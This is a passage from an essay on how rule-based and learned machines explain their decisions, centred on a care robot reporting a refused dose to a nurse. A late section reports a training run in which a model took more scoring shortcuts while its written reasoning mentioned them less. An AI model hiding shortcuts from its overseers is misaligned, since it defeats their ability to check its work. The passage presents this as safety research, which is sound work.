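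Some rules need little support. MYCIN had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, and Clancey thinks that pointing to common knowledge explains it well enough. Rules about the causes of disease need much more support. Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical justification. It tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, and the numbers depended on when people had entered the rules. MYCIN could therefore ask about alcoholism before steroids only because of the numbering, and a trace would record that order.

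In *Explaining reasoning*, a review of this research, Southwick (1991) concludes that "shallow rules give shallow explanations". In Southwick's example, a program diagnoses a clogged fuel filter in a broken-down car. The trace is that the engine spluttered and that a rule links spluttering to the filter. The deeper explanation is that a clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor. A driver who is told this and sees petrol flowing freely into the carburettor has grounds to reject the diagnosis. Southwick holds that an explanation should be judged by whether it helps people act on a conclusion or refute it.

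### Keeping the reasons for a rule

William Swartout's XPLAIN, a system from the early 1980s, supplied what MYCIN lacked. As Southwick describes it, designers wrote a model of the facts and causes in a field, together with principles for acting on them, and a component called the Writer produced the program from these. Each principle had a goal, a rationale that linked it to the model, and a method. The Writer broke the main goal into smaller ones until it reached steps that a computer could carry out, and it kept a record of how it had done this. The finished program could explain what it did by drawing on this record, the model and the principles, as well as its own trace.

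A designer could build the care robot in the same way, using a principle like this:

- Goal: keep patients from becoming disoriented.
- Rationale: missing this medicine causes disorientation, and a nurse who knows about it can help.
- Method: if a patient who has agreed to reports refuses a dose, tell the nurse.

The robot could then give at least part of the third answer in the table. The record would also help with maintenance. If the home switched to a medicine that patients could safely take a day late, the designer would know which rule had lost its purpose.

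However, such a record contains only what the designers believed. If they were wrong about the medicine, the robot would give their mistake as its justification. Clancey found that doctors very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, so a designer who asks experts for grounds may get a guess. In the 1970s, Clancey and colleagues saw these grounds as objective documentation of why a rule was right. By 1993, Clancey preferred to call them "design rationales", useful for improving a system over time, and noted that people can produce any number of rationalizations for or against a rule. This caution applies even more to ethical rules. The claim that disorientation is bad enough to override a patient's wish for privacy is a moral premise, and storing it in the robot does not support it.

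### Proofs that do not explain

A proof seems to offer more than a trace, because it shows that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. In *Explanation*, the logician Dowek (2023) asks whether a proof of a statement also explains it. Some proofs do make clear why a result holds, such as the proof that the perpendicular bisectors of a triangle's three sides meet at one point. The point where two of the bisectors meet is equally far from all three corners, so it must lie on the third bisector too.

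The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Appel, Haken and Koch proved it in 1976 by reducing all possible maps to 1,482 and checking by computer that each had a certain property. Dowek argues that this proof does not explain why the maps have that property. If someone drew 1,482 triangles and found that the bisectors met at a single point in every one, people would want an explanation of the coincidence.

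Dowek also compares two multiplications:

- 7,678 × 3,706 = 28,454,668
- 12,345,679 × 36 = 444,444,444

Long multiplication proves both. In the first, there seems to be nothing to explain. In the second, the row of 4s looks like more than chance, and another proof shows where it comes from:

1. 12,345,679 × 9 = 111,111,111.
2. For any digit n from 1 to 9, 12,345,679 × 9 × n = 111,111,111 × n (from 1, multiplying both sides by n).
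3. 12,345,679 × 36 = 444,444,444 (from 2, with n = 4).

Lewis Carroll used line 2 as a party trick. If a child's favourite digit was 7, he asked her to multiply 12,345,679 by 63, and she got a row of nine 7s.

Dowek uses such cases to define an explanation of a statement as a proof that first proves a general statement generically and then applies it to the particular case. The proof establishes A(x) for an arbitrary x, without going through the cases one by one, concludes ∀x A(x), and from this infers A(t) for the particular t. Someone who substitutes t from the start can still prove A(t), but the proof no longer contains the general statement. The proof of the four-colour theorem contains a general statement about all 1,482 maps but does not prove it generically. Dowek treats explanation as a matter of degree, since a proof with two cases can still explain something and one with twelve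 explains less.

A weather forecast applies a general procedure, the forecasting program, to a particular case, today's sensor readings, but nobody can follow the computation well enough to learn why Tokyo will be at 19°C tomorrow. Dowek therefore adds to the definition that the procedure must be short and quick to carry out.

A care robot's proof would be much shorter than the proof of the four-colour theorem, but proving a conclusion is still different from explaining it. A computer's certificate that the proof is valid may satisfy a regulator who trusts the checking program and accepts the premises, but it doesn't help the patient understand why telling the nurse was permitted.

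### Citing the action plan

Dowek applies the definition to a clerk who refuses a bank loan. The clerk explains that the bank rejects all applications without a guarantor and that this application has none. The general statement needs no real proof here, because it is the bank's own rule and can serve as an axiom. The robot's action plan gives an explanation of the same form:

1. The robot tells the nurse whenever a patient who has agreed to reports refuses a dose (the action plan).
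2. This patient agreed to reports and refused a dose (the facts).
3. The robot told the nurse (from 1 and 2).

Hooker and Kim are therefore right, by Dowek's definition, that a machine can explain an act by citing its plan. Their requirement that a plan be maximal also improves the explanation, because Dowek holds that a more general statement explains more. The self-driving ambulance described earlier had a separate rule for each route and time of day. Other drivers would learn very little from the rule that fired, but the plan to use the siren whenever it saves time would explain every trip.

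But the designer may have put only the narrow rules into the ambulance. Unless the designer also stores that plan, as XPLAIN would have done, the ambulance can't cite it and, like MYCIN, can only replay a rule.

A more serious problem is that line 3 is only a description of what the robot did and does not establish that it acted well. Dowek points out that if a bank's rule depended on an applicant's gender, sexual orientation or eye colour, the rule would still explain the decision and make it completely transparent. Even then, the explanation has some moral value, because an applicant who knows the rule can object to it. In Hooker and Kim's own example of a watch thief, the thief's plan explains the theft very well but does not justify it.

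Hooker and Kim could reply that the robot's plan, unlike the thief's, has passed their ethical tests. This is a good reply, but it means the justification lies in the tests, so the robot would have to cite those as well. For the reporting rule, the robot would have to include the argument that reporting with consent interferes with none of the patient's plans, and the assumption that reporting does more good than keeping quiet. A patient who thinks the reports do more harm than good could then dispute that assumption, which isn't stated in the rule itself.

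Dowek also suggests a possible cut-off, under which a procedure and its input count as an explanation only if together they are shorter than the statement they explain. This would exclude the clerk's explanation, since "this application was rejected" is shorter than the rule behind it. The cut-off might work better for a long list of decisions that one short rule could summarize.

### Why something was not required

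The patient might also ask, "Did you have to tell the nurse?" If the answer is no, a proof that telling was permitted does not explain it. Nor does a failed search for a proof that telling was obligatory, since the program may have stopped too soon. Lyon and van Berkel designed an algorithm that always finishes. It produces a proof if a statement follows from the premises, and otherwise a counter-model, which is a set of possible worlds where the premises are true and the statement is false. They use John Horty's logic of what agents ought to see to, which the example of the two hospital robots also used.

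In their main example, Yara has promised to return a hammer to Kai before noon. She is free to go or not, and one of her options is to walk. Walking would get her there in time. Does it follow that she ought to walk? The algorithm answers with a model of four worlds:

| World | Yara arrives before noon | Yara walks | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | yes | no | no |
| u | no | no | no |
| v | yes | yes | no |
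| z | yes | no | yes |

Yara ought to do whatever she does in every acceptable world. The only acceptable world here is z, where she arrives on time without walking, perhaps by bus. All the premises are true in this model, but "Yara ought to walk" is false. If walking were the only way to arrive before noon, the algorithm would produce a proof that she ought to walk.

This is a good explanation of why walking is not obligatory, because it shows another way to keep the promise. It describes Yara's situation less well. In world v she walks and arrives on time, yet the model does not count v as acceptable, so in this model she ought not to walk, although nothing in the story forbids it. This happened because the algorithm only had to make one statement false and did not also have to make walking permissible. Counting v as acceptable too would fix this and still show that Yara need not walk.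 A designer who used counter-models to answer patients would have to check for such accidental details.

Suppose the care robot's duty is to make sure someone checks on a patient who misses a dose, and the robot could call either the nurse or the doctor on duty. The counter-model would contain an acceptable world where the robot calls the doctor. The robot could then explain that it had to call someone, but not necessarily the nurse. The trace would not show this, because it records only the rule that fired.

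The same algorithm can check whether an act complies with a set of duties by looking for a proof that the agent ought not to do it. If there is no such proof, the act complies. Yara may therefore take the car, since nothing in the premises connects the car with her promise. The lack of a proof is weak support for the second answer in the table, because an act also complies if nobody wrote the rule against it.

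Lyon and van Berkel intend these explanations for experts and acknowledge that a layperson may find an informal proof with gaps clearer. Their proofs can also include premises that the conclusion does not need. For example, if walking is the only way for Yara to arrive in time, the fact that walking gets her there in time is irrelevant to her duty to walk, but it may still appear in the proof. Lyon and van Berkel suggest adding relevance conditions to the proof system to remove such premises.

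Lyon and van Berkel's proof system is also in tension with Dowek's definition. They designed it so that a proof uses only formulas that already occur in the statement it proves. This makes automatic search manageable, but it excludes helpful general statements, such as the one about multiplying by any digit, unless someone has included them among the premises.

### Arguments and their attackers

In *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) cite Hooker and Kim among the researchers who count transparent reasoning as an advantage of deontic logic. They reply that a trace of a deduction may be clear to some people but "will forever remain opaque to others", and propose explaining a decision by the arguments for and against it.

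Their example is a later version of the Andersons' robot for elderly people. A patient has refused a medicine after a reminder, and the robot has not yet warned the patient that it will notify an overseer. The robot scores its possible actions on seven duties, of which four matter here:

| | Stay ready for work | Avoid harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
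| Notify the overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Charge the battery | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Look for another task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Each of these actions satisfies at least one duty, so there is an argument for each that its consequences are acceptable and the robot should therefore do it. The counterarguments come from a principle learned from ethicists' verdicts. The principle ranks warning above notifying, so the argument for notifying is attacked by the argument that if the consequences of warning are acceptable, those of notifying are not. No argument attacks the one for warning, so the robot warns the patient.

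If asked why it did not notify the overseer, the robot could answer that a warning avoids as much harm and violates the patient's autonomy less. If asked why it did not charge its battery, it could answer that avoiding harm was more important than being ready for work, even if this meant violating the patient's autonomy to some extent. These answers compare the chosen action with a rejected one, which a list of the rules that fired may not do.

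Arguments can also defend each other. Suppose one sensor reports a low battery and another a full one. Each reading counts against the other, but the full reading does so only on the assumption that the battery is working normally. A fault report attacks that assumption and so defends the low reading. The robot accepts that the battery is low and can explain why it disregarded the other sensor.

This may not be easier to follow than a proof. Even the small medication case produces ten arguments, and Liao and colleagues do not test whether people understand them better, though other researchers have compared kinds of explanation in experiments. The explanation also stops at the learned principle. If a patient asks why avoiding harm should outrank autonomy here, the robot has no further argument. Liao and colleagues plan to connect the principle to the cases it was learned from, so that the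 robot could cite a similar case that ethicists had judged, but this would report their verdict without giving a reason for it.

### What counts in favour of telling

The fourth answer in the table, that the patient would soon have been disoriented and the nurse could help, gives the kind of reason that the other answers may leave out. Knoks and Slavkovik draw on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral and other norms have in common. They distinguish overall verdicts, such as "right" or "permissible", from the considerations that contribute to them. One can explain why an act was right by citing the reasons for and against it, but one needs a moral theory to explain why something counts as a reason.

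A utilitarian might hold that the patient's disorientation matters because it causes suffering, and a Kantian because it stops the patient from acting rationally. Both can accept that it was a reason to tell the nurse, so the robot can give this answer without taking a side. A proof from Hooker and Kim's principles is less neutral, since a patient who rejects those principles has no reason to accept its conclusion. However, stating a reason does not show that the robot acted on it, and whether a machine can have reasons of its own is a separate question.

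The if-part of an action plan does not necessarily contain such reasons, because it lists only what the agent takes to be sufficient reason, and an agent can be wrong about this, as the thief is. The conditions in the reporting rule are that the patient has consented and has refused the dose. Consent removes an objection to telling the nurse but does not count in favour of it. The refusal does count in favour, but only because the patient will become disoriented without the medicine, which the rule does not mention.

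An action plan also leaves out considerations that counted against the act but were outweighed. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss someone who saves a drowning child and so breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner. Saving the child is clearly right, but the promise still counts for something, which helps explain why the person feels a need to apologize. Similarly, the patient's wish to keep the refusal private may have counted against telling the nurse, even if the risk of disorientation outweighed it. The Andersons' robot records such a consideration when it scores notifying at −2 for autonomy. Hooker and Kim's plan does not, although their utility test could count the patient's distress at being reported.

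## Whether a rule can be the machine's own reason

A care robot that tells a nurse that a patient refused a dose could truthfully explain that the patient was at risk of disorientation. But if the robot would have told the nurse even if there had been no risk, the risk was a good reason for the act but not the robot's own reason. In their 2019 paper, Hooker and Kim set out what acting for a reason involves and argued that a machine that can do this would be an ethical machine.

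### Causes and reasons

They draw their distinction between action and mere behaviour, such as a hiccup, from a dual standpoint theory, which holds that an action can be explained both by its physical causes and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite can be explained only by its causes, because nobody can reasonably suppose that the mosquito noticed its hunger, considered how to satisfy it and decided to bite.

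The theory is meant to allow for choice even if earlier causes determine what people do. Hooker and Kim cite an experiment in which an MRI scanner detected changes in people's brains a few seconds before they decided to move a finger. If brain chemistry has already determined the decision, there seems to be no free choice and so no ethics. Hooker and Kim reply, following Kant, that people can still view themselves as acting if they can give reasons that others can evaluate. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick makes a similar point in *Methods of Ethics*, where he says that rational action remains rational however completely earlier causes determine it. Hooker and Kim concede that their theory may not fully solve the problem of free will, and they do not argue for it at length. They need it only to distinguish action from mere behaviour.

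This distinction leaves open whether a machine can act. Circuits determine what a robot does, but people can act even though neurons determine what they do.

The same fact can be a cause in one case and part of a reason in another. Suppose a driver once had a serious accident on a bridge and now avoids it. If the driver reasons that the memory would make crossing unpleasant, the memory is part of a reason and avoiding the bridge is an action, even if the bridge is as safe as any other route. If the driver turns away without any reason in mind, the memory is only a cause.

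### The argument that autonomous machines are ethical

AI researchers usually call a machine autonomous if it works without human control. Hooker and Kim call this independence and agree that it is dangerous, since an independent robot told to make dinner might put its owner's cat in the microwave. In their view, autonomy also requires a rational basis. A child who answers "5" to "What is 2 + 2?" and calls this an autonomous choice has misunderstood the word. They then argue as follows:

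1. An act is autonomous only if the agent's reasons can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an act only if they are coherent.
3. Reasons are coherent only if they satisfy ethical principles.
4. Therefore no autonomous act is unethical.

Their summary has "if" in line 1, where the argument needs "only if" to be valid, but their definition of autonomous action supplies the "only if".

Line 1 is a reasonable definition but hard to apply. People readily say that a thermostat turned on the heating because the room was cold. Hooker and Kim require that it be reasonable to attribute reasons to the agent, so they need a way to tell when such an attribution is real and when it is only a convenient way of talking.

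Line 2 is true if coherent reasons are simply ones that make the behaviour intelligible. By that standard, the watch thief's reasons are coherent, because a store detective who knew them could predict that the thief would leave empty-handed if a guard appeared. Even conflicting commitments can explain what people do. Someone who promises to attend two meetings at noon may have a clear reason for each promise.

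Line 3 uses a much stricter standard of coherence, because the reasons must still hold if everyone acts on them. The thief's reasons fail this test but still explain the theft. For both lines to be true, "explain" has to mean more than making behaviour intelligible, and Hooker and Kim seem to intend a stronger meaning. On their account, a thief whose plan fails the test has both adopted and not adopted the plan, so there is no single decision for the reasons to explain.

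The argument is valid with this stronger meaning. But under line 1, an act is now autonomous only if its reasons pass an ethical test, so the conclusion follows almost by definition. Line 3 also depends on the disputed step from the universality of reason to the generalization principle.

A definition of autonomy cannot make a machine safer. If a self-driving ambulance misuses its siren, engineers can conclude that it was not truly autonomous, but other drivers will still have pulled over unnecessarily. Hooker and Kim accept that they offer a better concept of autonomy, not an engineering solution.

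### If wrongdoing is not action

The argument also seems to excuse wrongdoers. If theft is not an action, it resembles a hiccup, and nobody deserves blame for a hiccup. Sidgwick, in *The Kantian Conception of Free Will* (1888), made this objection to Kant. He found two kinds of freedom in Kant's work:

- Rational freedom, which people have in proportion as they act rationally.
- Neutral freedom, which people exercise in choosing between good and evil, whichever they choose.

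Kant needs neutral freedom to explain blame. In his own example, a thief is responsible because he could have chosen not to steal. But Kant often describes a free will as one that acts according to the moral law, and a thief lacks this rational freedom. Sidgwick thought Kant could not fix this just by changing a word, because he would lose his account of responsibility if he kept only rational freedom. If he kept only neutral freedom, he would have to give up the inspiring idea that people realize their true selves by doing right, since a scoundrel's choices express his self just as fully.

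In *Perfect Freedom*, Brink (2024) defends a reply by the nineteenth-century philosopher T. H. Green. Green thought Kant should have identified freedom and responsibility with the capacity to be guided by practical reason, whether or not someone uses it properly. The thief had this capacity and used it badly, so the thief is to blame. Brink adds that this fits Kant's distinction between respect, which is due to anyone with the capacity, and esteem, which is due to those who use it well.

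Hooker and Kim could easily adopt this reply. They already say that a person with hiccups is an agent because the person is capable of action, and they describe ethics as a call to exercise that capacity. But they would then have to give up their conclusion, because if autonomy is a capacity, an autonomous machine can misuse it, as the thief did. I think Green's account is better, and it means that making a machine autonomous would not guarantee that it was ethical.

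Christine Korsgaard has tried to keep a closer link between acting and acting well. According to Garnett's review of her book *Self-Constitution*, she holds that anyone who tries to act is thereby trying to conform to the principles of practical reason, so a bad action is a defective attempt to do so. *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* defends the related view that agents can break the categorical imperative as a rule for their conduct but cannot question it as a rule that makes them agents. Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, argues that Korsgaard's account does not adequately explain evil. Someone who carefully plans and carries out a cruel act hardly seems to have tried to act well and failed.

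### Why be an agent?

David Enoch objects to any attempt to derive ethics from the nature of agency. He imagines a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks the feature from which ethical principles are supposed to follow. Even if the principles do follow from what it is to be an agent, Enoch asks, why should anyone be an agent rather than a shmagent?

*The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) sets out Enoch's objection with an analogy to chess. Chess players aim at checkmate, which makes some moves correct. But if the building is about to collapse, the correctness of a move gives the player no reason to stay and make it. The rules of chess matter only to people who have a reason to play. Enoch concludes that the principles of agency likewise matter only to those who have a reason to be agents, and that this reason must come from somewhere else.

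Some philosophers reply that nobody can opt out of agency. Silverstein rejects this because people stop being agents whenever they fall asleep. He replies instead that an agent can sensibly ask whether to remain one, for example when choosing between a local and a general anaesthetic. The principles of agency can answer that question, even if the answer is to take the general anaesthetic. Something that is not an agent cannot act for reasons, so there is no question about what reasons it has. Chess is different because a player who leaves the board can still ask what to do next. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* also argues that the nature of agency can give agents reasons even if there is no reason to be an agent.

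Silverstein's reply works fairly well for people, although it does not establish which principles follow from agency, but it helps much less with machines. A designer who asks whether to build an agent or a shmagent is an agent asking an ordinary question about something else. Silverstein also says that squirrels do all sorts of things without having reasons for action. A shmagent robot would likewise have no reasons for action, and no obligations, but it could still drive an ambulance. Hooker and Kim recognize the danger, and want laws and standards to ensure that independent machines are also truly autonomous. The case for such laws rests on what people have reason to do, whatever is true of the machines.

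### Whose reasons a rule states

In the 2018 paper, Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the agent because they do not regard machines as autonomous enough to have obligations. If the robot tells a patient, "I told the nurse because you had agreed to reports and refused the dose", it is at best reporting the programmer's reasons. The formulas obscure this, because in the medication policy the letter *a* stands for the system that notifies the supervisor. The box should therefore describe what that system must rationally believe, but in the paper's prose the beliefs that matter are the programmer's.

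The rule may not even state the programmer's reasons. If the programmer wrote it because the care home's insurer insisted, the if-part would still mention only consent and refusal.

The if-then form does not make these conditions the robot's reasons either. Hooker and Kim say that the conditions in a person's action plan are considerations the person regards as sufficient, not psychological causes. In a rule-based machine, the conditions are causes, because the program runs the command to notify when both are true. A thermostat works in the same way, so the form of the rule does not show that the robot's behaviour can be explained by reasons as well as causes.

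The 2019 paper describes a machine that would have plans of its own. A truly autonomous ambulance would have to do the following:

- Form a plan for using its siren and supply the reasons in the if-part.
- Identify the general plan behind any narrower rules.
- Work out what would happen if every ambulance followed the general plan.
- Assess whether its beliefs about other drivers are rational.
- Check whether the plan interferes with other agents' plans.
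- Give up the plan if it fails.

Hooker and Kim called this "an extremely daunting challenge", and thought that engineers might meet it only in limited areas such as driving or household chores. The goal looks less remote than it did in 2019, because language models can now write out such thought experiments. The second step is also easier with software than with people. Engineers can run the ambulance through thousands of invented trips to find out when it would use the siren, but they can only guess what a human driver would have done on the way to day care.

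Hooker and Kim say such a machine would need only "the formal properties of agency", not feelings, sympathy or loyalty. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* also holds that a machine that is generally intelligent and good must make its own moral judgements. But Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, find it plausible that robots will lack capacities that human moral decisions depend on, such as empathy.

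### Following a rule and conforming to one

Planets conform to the laws of motion without following them. A rule-based robot does more than conform, because it contains a statement of its rule that helps produce its behaviour. It is harder than it looks to decide whether this counts as following the rule.

Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), imagined a pupil who learns to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil is correct up to 1,000 but then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and insists that this is going on in the same way. The pupil's earlier answers fit both the teacher's rule and a rule that changes at 1,000. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke sharpened the problem with an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. He asked what fact about someone who has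 never added numbers that large shows that they have always meant plus and not quus.

The care robot's log raises the same problem. A thousand reported refusals fit the rule "report every refusal", but they also fit "report every refusal until 2030, then report none". The program mentions no date, but reading it does not settle by itself which rule the robot follows. If a worn-out chip stopped the reports in 2030, engineers would call this a malfunction. Yet Kripke argues that a machine's physical behaviour does not show whether it has broken down or correctly carried out a different program. The stoppage counts as a malfunction because the designers intended the reports to continue, so the standard for applying the robot's rule correctly comes from people.

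This would set the robot apart if people had their own internal standards, but Kripke argued that no fact about an individual settles which rule they follow. On his reading of Wittgenstein, a community counts people as following a rule when their answers agree with everyone else's and they accept correction. If so, a robot that accepted correction might qualify too. Critics who think people grasp rules in some deeper way need to explain what that involves and why a machine could not do it.

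### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections to autonomous weapons. One is that no list of rules can replace moral judgement, which is close to the particularists' view. The other would apply even to a weapon that never chose a wrong target:

1. To act for a reason, an agent must have some attitude towards it, such as a belief that it counts in favour of the act.
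2. Machines have no such attitudes.
3. Machines therefore cannot act for the right reasons (from 1 and 2).
4. There is a serious moral objection to leaving life-or-death decisions to something that cannot act for the right reasons.

Purves and colleagues support line 4 with two examples of human soldiers. A sociopathic soldier might obey the laws of war without any moral motive. A racist soldier might kill only legitimate targets but do it out of hatred. Most people would be uneasy about sending either into battle, even though neither kills anyone unlawfully. Purves and colleagues allow that other considerations can outweigh the objection, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

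Functionalists would dispute line 2. They define a mental state by what causes it and what it does, not by what it is made of. If a state of the robot arises from evidence that a patient is in danger, leads the robot to get help and disappears when the evidence turns out to be wrong, a functionalist can call it a belief. Hooker and Kim's remark about formal properties suggests that they would agree.

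Functionalism also offers a way to find out which reason an agent acted on: change the facts and see whether the behaviour changes. Knoks and Slavkovik contrast a donor who gives to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying with one who gives to look good. The second donor would presumably stop if nobody could find out. The same test separates two care robots, assuming that the patient has agreed to reports about any missed medicine:

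| What happens | Robot with the reporting rule | Robot that responds to the danger |
|---|---|---|
| The patient refuses the dose and is at risk | tells the nurse | tells the nurse |
| The patient refuses the dose after getting the medicine by injection | tells the nurse | does not tell the nurse |
| The patient takes the dose but vomits it up | does not tell the nurse | tells the nurse |

The robots behave identically on an ordinary evening, but the one with the reporting rule responds to refusals rather than to danger. Even a functionalist should therefore deny that it acts to protect the patient. This is a counterexample to Hooker and Kim's simple rule that doesn't depend on claims about consciousness.

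Functionalists can account for the sociopathic soldier in a similar way. This soldier obeys the laws of war but would presumably behave differently if the orders changed or the penalties disappeared. A machine that reliably responded to the moral facts would not have this fault. Knoks and Slavkovik describe an artificial agent that does. The agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them, so it asks a companion. It then does whichever earns the reward, so its behaviour may be moral, but only incidentally.

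Purves and colleagues could answer that a machine may respond to all the right facts without understanding any of them. Better rules for robots will not settle that dispute, because it is about minds in general. Still, given the functionalist reply, anyone who asserts line 2 must explain what a machine with the right pattern of responses lacks, and why that matters to the patient.

### Machines that answer challenges

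Some researchers have designed machines that would make their reasons explicit so that people could dispute them. In Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, the example is a hospital robot that serves three patients and must sometimes recharge. Requests do not state their urgency, because patients might mark everything as urgent. The robot has only probabilities for what a patient wants, which could be anything from a glass of water to resuscitation. It has two principles:

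- If the task is urgent, answer the request.
- If the task is not urgent and the battery is too low to do it and get back to the charger, recharge.

For each possible case, the robot constructs an argument from each principle that applies. An argument's strength is the probability of the case multiplied by the importance of the principle. The robot adds up the strengths in favour of each option, adds the option's expected utility for the robot's ordinary work, and picks the option with the highest total. It then stores the whole network of arguments.

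Suppose the battery is low and there is a 20% chance that the request is urgent. Let the principles have importance 50 and 10, and let the expected utilities be 2 for answering and 5 for recharging:

| | Strength of arguments | Expected utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Recharge | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 5 | 13 |

The robot recharges, although the moral arguments favour answering the request. A relative could discover this from the stored arguments and object. The stored arguments would also expose a weakness in the method. If the designers double the importance of both principles, their relative importance stays the same, but the totals become 22 and 21 and the robot answers the request. The ranking of the principles does not determine which scale is right.

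Baum and colleagues admit they cannot guarantee that the robot will attempt a rescue whenever it has a chance of saving a life, but they claim its behaviour is always "justifiable". This is too generous, since the justification is only as good as the principles and numbers people entered. The justification does have the advantage of using the same arguments that produced the decision. Baum and colleagues warn that arguments reconstructed afterwards, from a component nobody can inspect, might not reflect the true reasons. They leave open how to turn the stored network into an explanation a patient could use.

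In *Reasonable Machines*, Benzmüller and Lomfeld accept reasons that a machine finds after choosing an act. They propose adding an "ethico-legal governor" to an opaque AI system. When the system suggests an act, the governor searches for a justification under moral and legal rules that regulators have written down. Benzmüller and Lomfeld compare this to how people, according to many current psychological theories, act on intuition and find reasons later. They argue that society can ignore someone's original motive if the act and the reasons given for it meet society's standards.

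This is a sensible way to check a decision, but a skilled advocate can justify almost anything. The governor's reasons help to explain what the machine does only if the governor blocks acts for which it finds no justification, because having a justification is then a condition for acting. Benzmüller and Lomfeld also suggest using these reasons to train the system that proposes the acts, so that its proposals might gradually come to fit them.

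A machine that could answer challenges would come closer to having a reason of its own, rather than just a rule. Suppose the patient objects, "I had the injection this afternoon." A robot that merely repeats its rule gives no sign of acting for a reason. If it checks the record, withdraws its report and stays silent in similar cases, it treats the danger as what matters and its rule as something it can misapply. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* similarly requires military robots to be able to interpret human blame and respond to it. A robot that corrects itself when challenged does about as much as functionalists could ask for and meets Kripke's requirement of accepting correction, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks that acting for a reason takes conscious understanding.

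The patient might instead object that privacy matters more than a night of confusion. Like the Andersons' robot, this one could cite its weights but would have no further argument unless its designers had supplied one. A nurse may have learned from others that safety comes first, but the patient can persuade the nurse to think again. Designers could let the robot revise its weights in the same way. Its reasons would then be more its own, but the designers could no longer be sure it would keep to the principles they had tested.

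## Explanations when parts of the machine are learned

A robot can correct itself when someone challenges its explanation only if the explanation is what researchers call faithful, meaning that it states what actually produced the decision. A machine made entirely of rules has a large advantage here. Its program reports a refusal because two recorded facts match the if-part of a rule, and its trace lists that rule and those facts. An engineer can confirm this by changing one of the facts and running the program again, which should make the report disappear. The trace may still explain little, as MYCIN's often did, but the program did not make it up afterwards.

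A care robot could hardly consist only of rules. It would need neural networks, which learn from examples, to recognize speech and faces, and its designers might use a language model for conversation.

### Written reasoning that leaves things out

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes this text as a boon for safety researchers. The text influences the answer but, as the paper's title suggests, it may not mention everything else that did.

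Training can make the omissions worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of scoring well without doing the task properly. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

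| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the number then grew by 26%, as the signs of shortcuts did. The shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have seen an improvement while the model's behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer used to compute the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Google gives this result as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

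At the end of the run, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts, so it was worth reading. But it is an account that may omit things, whereas a rule-based program's trace is a record of what the program did. A programmer could leave a rule out of a trace by mistake or on purpose. In Google's run, ordinary training pressure caused the omissions without anyone intending them.

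Learned models may also write out less of their reasoning in future. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers have noticed that OpenAI's Astra seems to do less of its reasoning in visible text. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that it seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head".

### From the microphone to the verdict

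Designers can keep the rules and use learning only to supply the facts. Suppose that the care robot offers the evening dose and the patient answers, "Not now, maybe after the news." The robot tells the nurse, and its full record looks like this:

| Step | What happens | Explained? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The microphone records the patient's voice. | Yes, anyone can play the recording |
| 2 | A network turns the sound into words. | No, but a listener can check the words |
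| 3 | A second network gives a score of 0.93 that the words are a refusal. | No |
| 4 | The program compares 0.93 with its cut-off of 0.9 and records "the patient refused". | Yes, apart from the choice of 0.9 |
| 5 | The program finds the patient's consent on file. | Yes |
| 6 | The reporting rule applies, and the robot tells the nurse. | Yes |
| 7 | A proof shows that telling the nurse was permitted. | In part, because it assumes that reports do more good than silence |

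Every line of this record is faithful, including the third, because the network did produce that score. But the patient is likely to ask, "Why did you think I was refusing?", and the robot can answer only with a number. The patient may have meant to take the medicine half an hour later. If a programmer had written a rule for recognizing refusals, the patient could see that the rule ignored the words "after the news" and object. A designer could have a language model explain the score in a sentence, but the explanation could leave out what determined the score, as a chain of thought can.

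Engineers can still measure how often the network is wrong. Suppose the robot offers 1,000 doses and patients refuse 40 of them. The network detects 95% of the refusals and mistakes 2.5% of the other answers for refusals. The robot then makes 38 correct reports of refusal and 24 false ones, so more than a third of its reports are false. Each false report would come with a trace in which every rule had been applied correctly. Knowing the error rate would give the nurse a reason to ask the patient before assuming the robot was right, though it wouldn't explain what happened tonight.

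### Dividing the work between rules and learning

Kim and colleagues propose a similar division for the ethical tests themselves. Their principles generate the test propositions, and machine learning estimates whether these are true. Learning is to do "none of the normative work". For the ambulance, the division looks like this:

1. The plan is to use the siren whenever it saves time.
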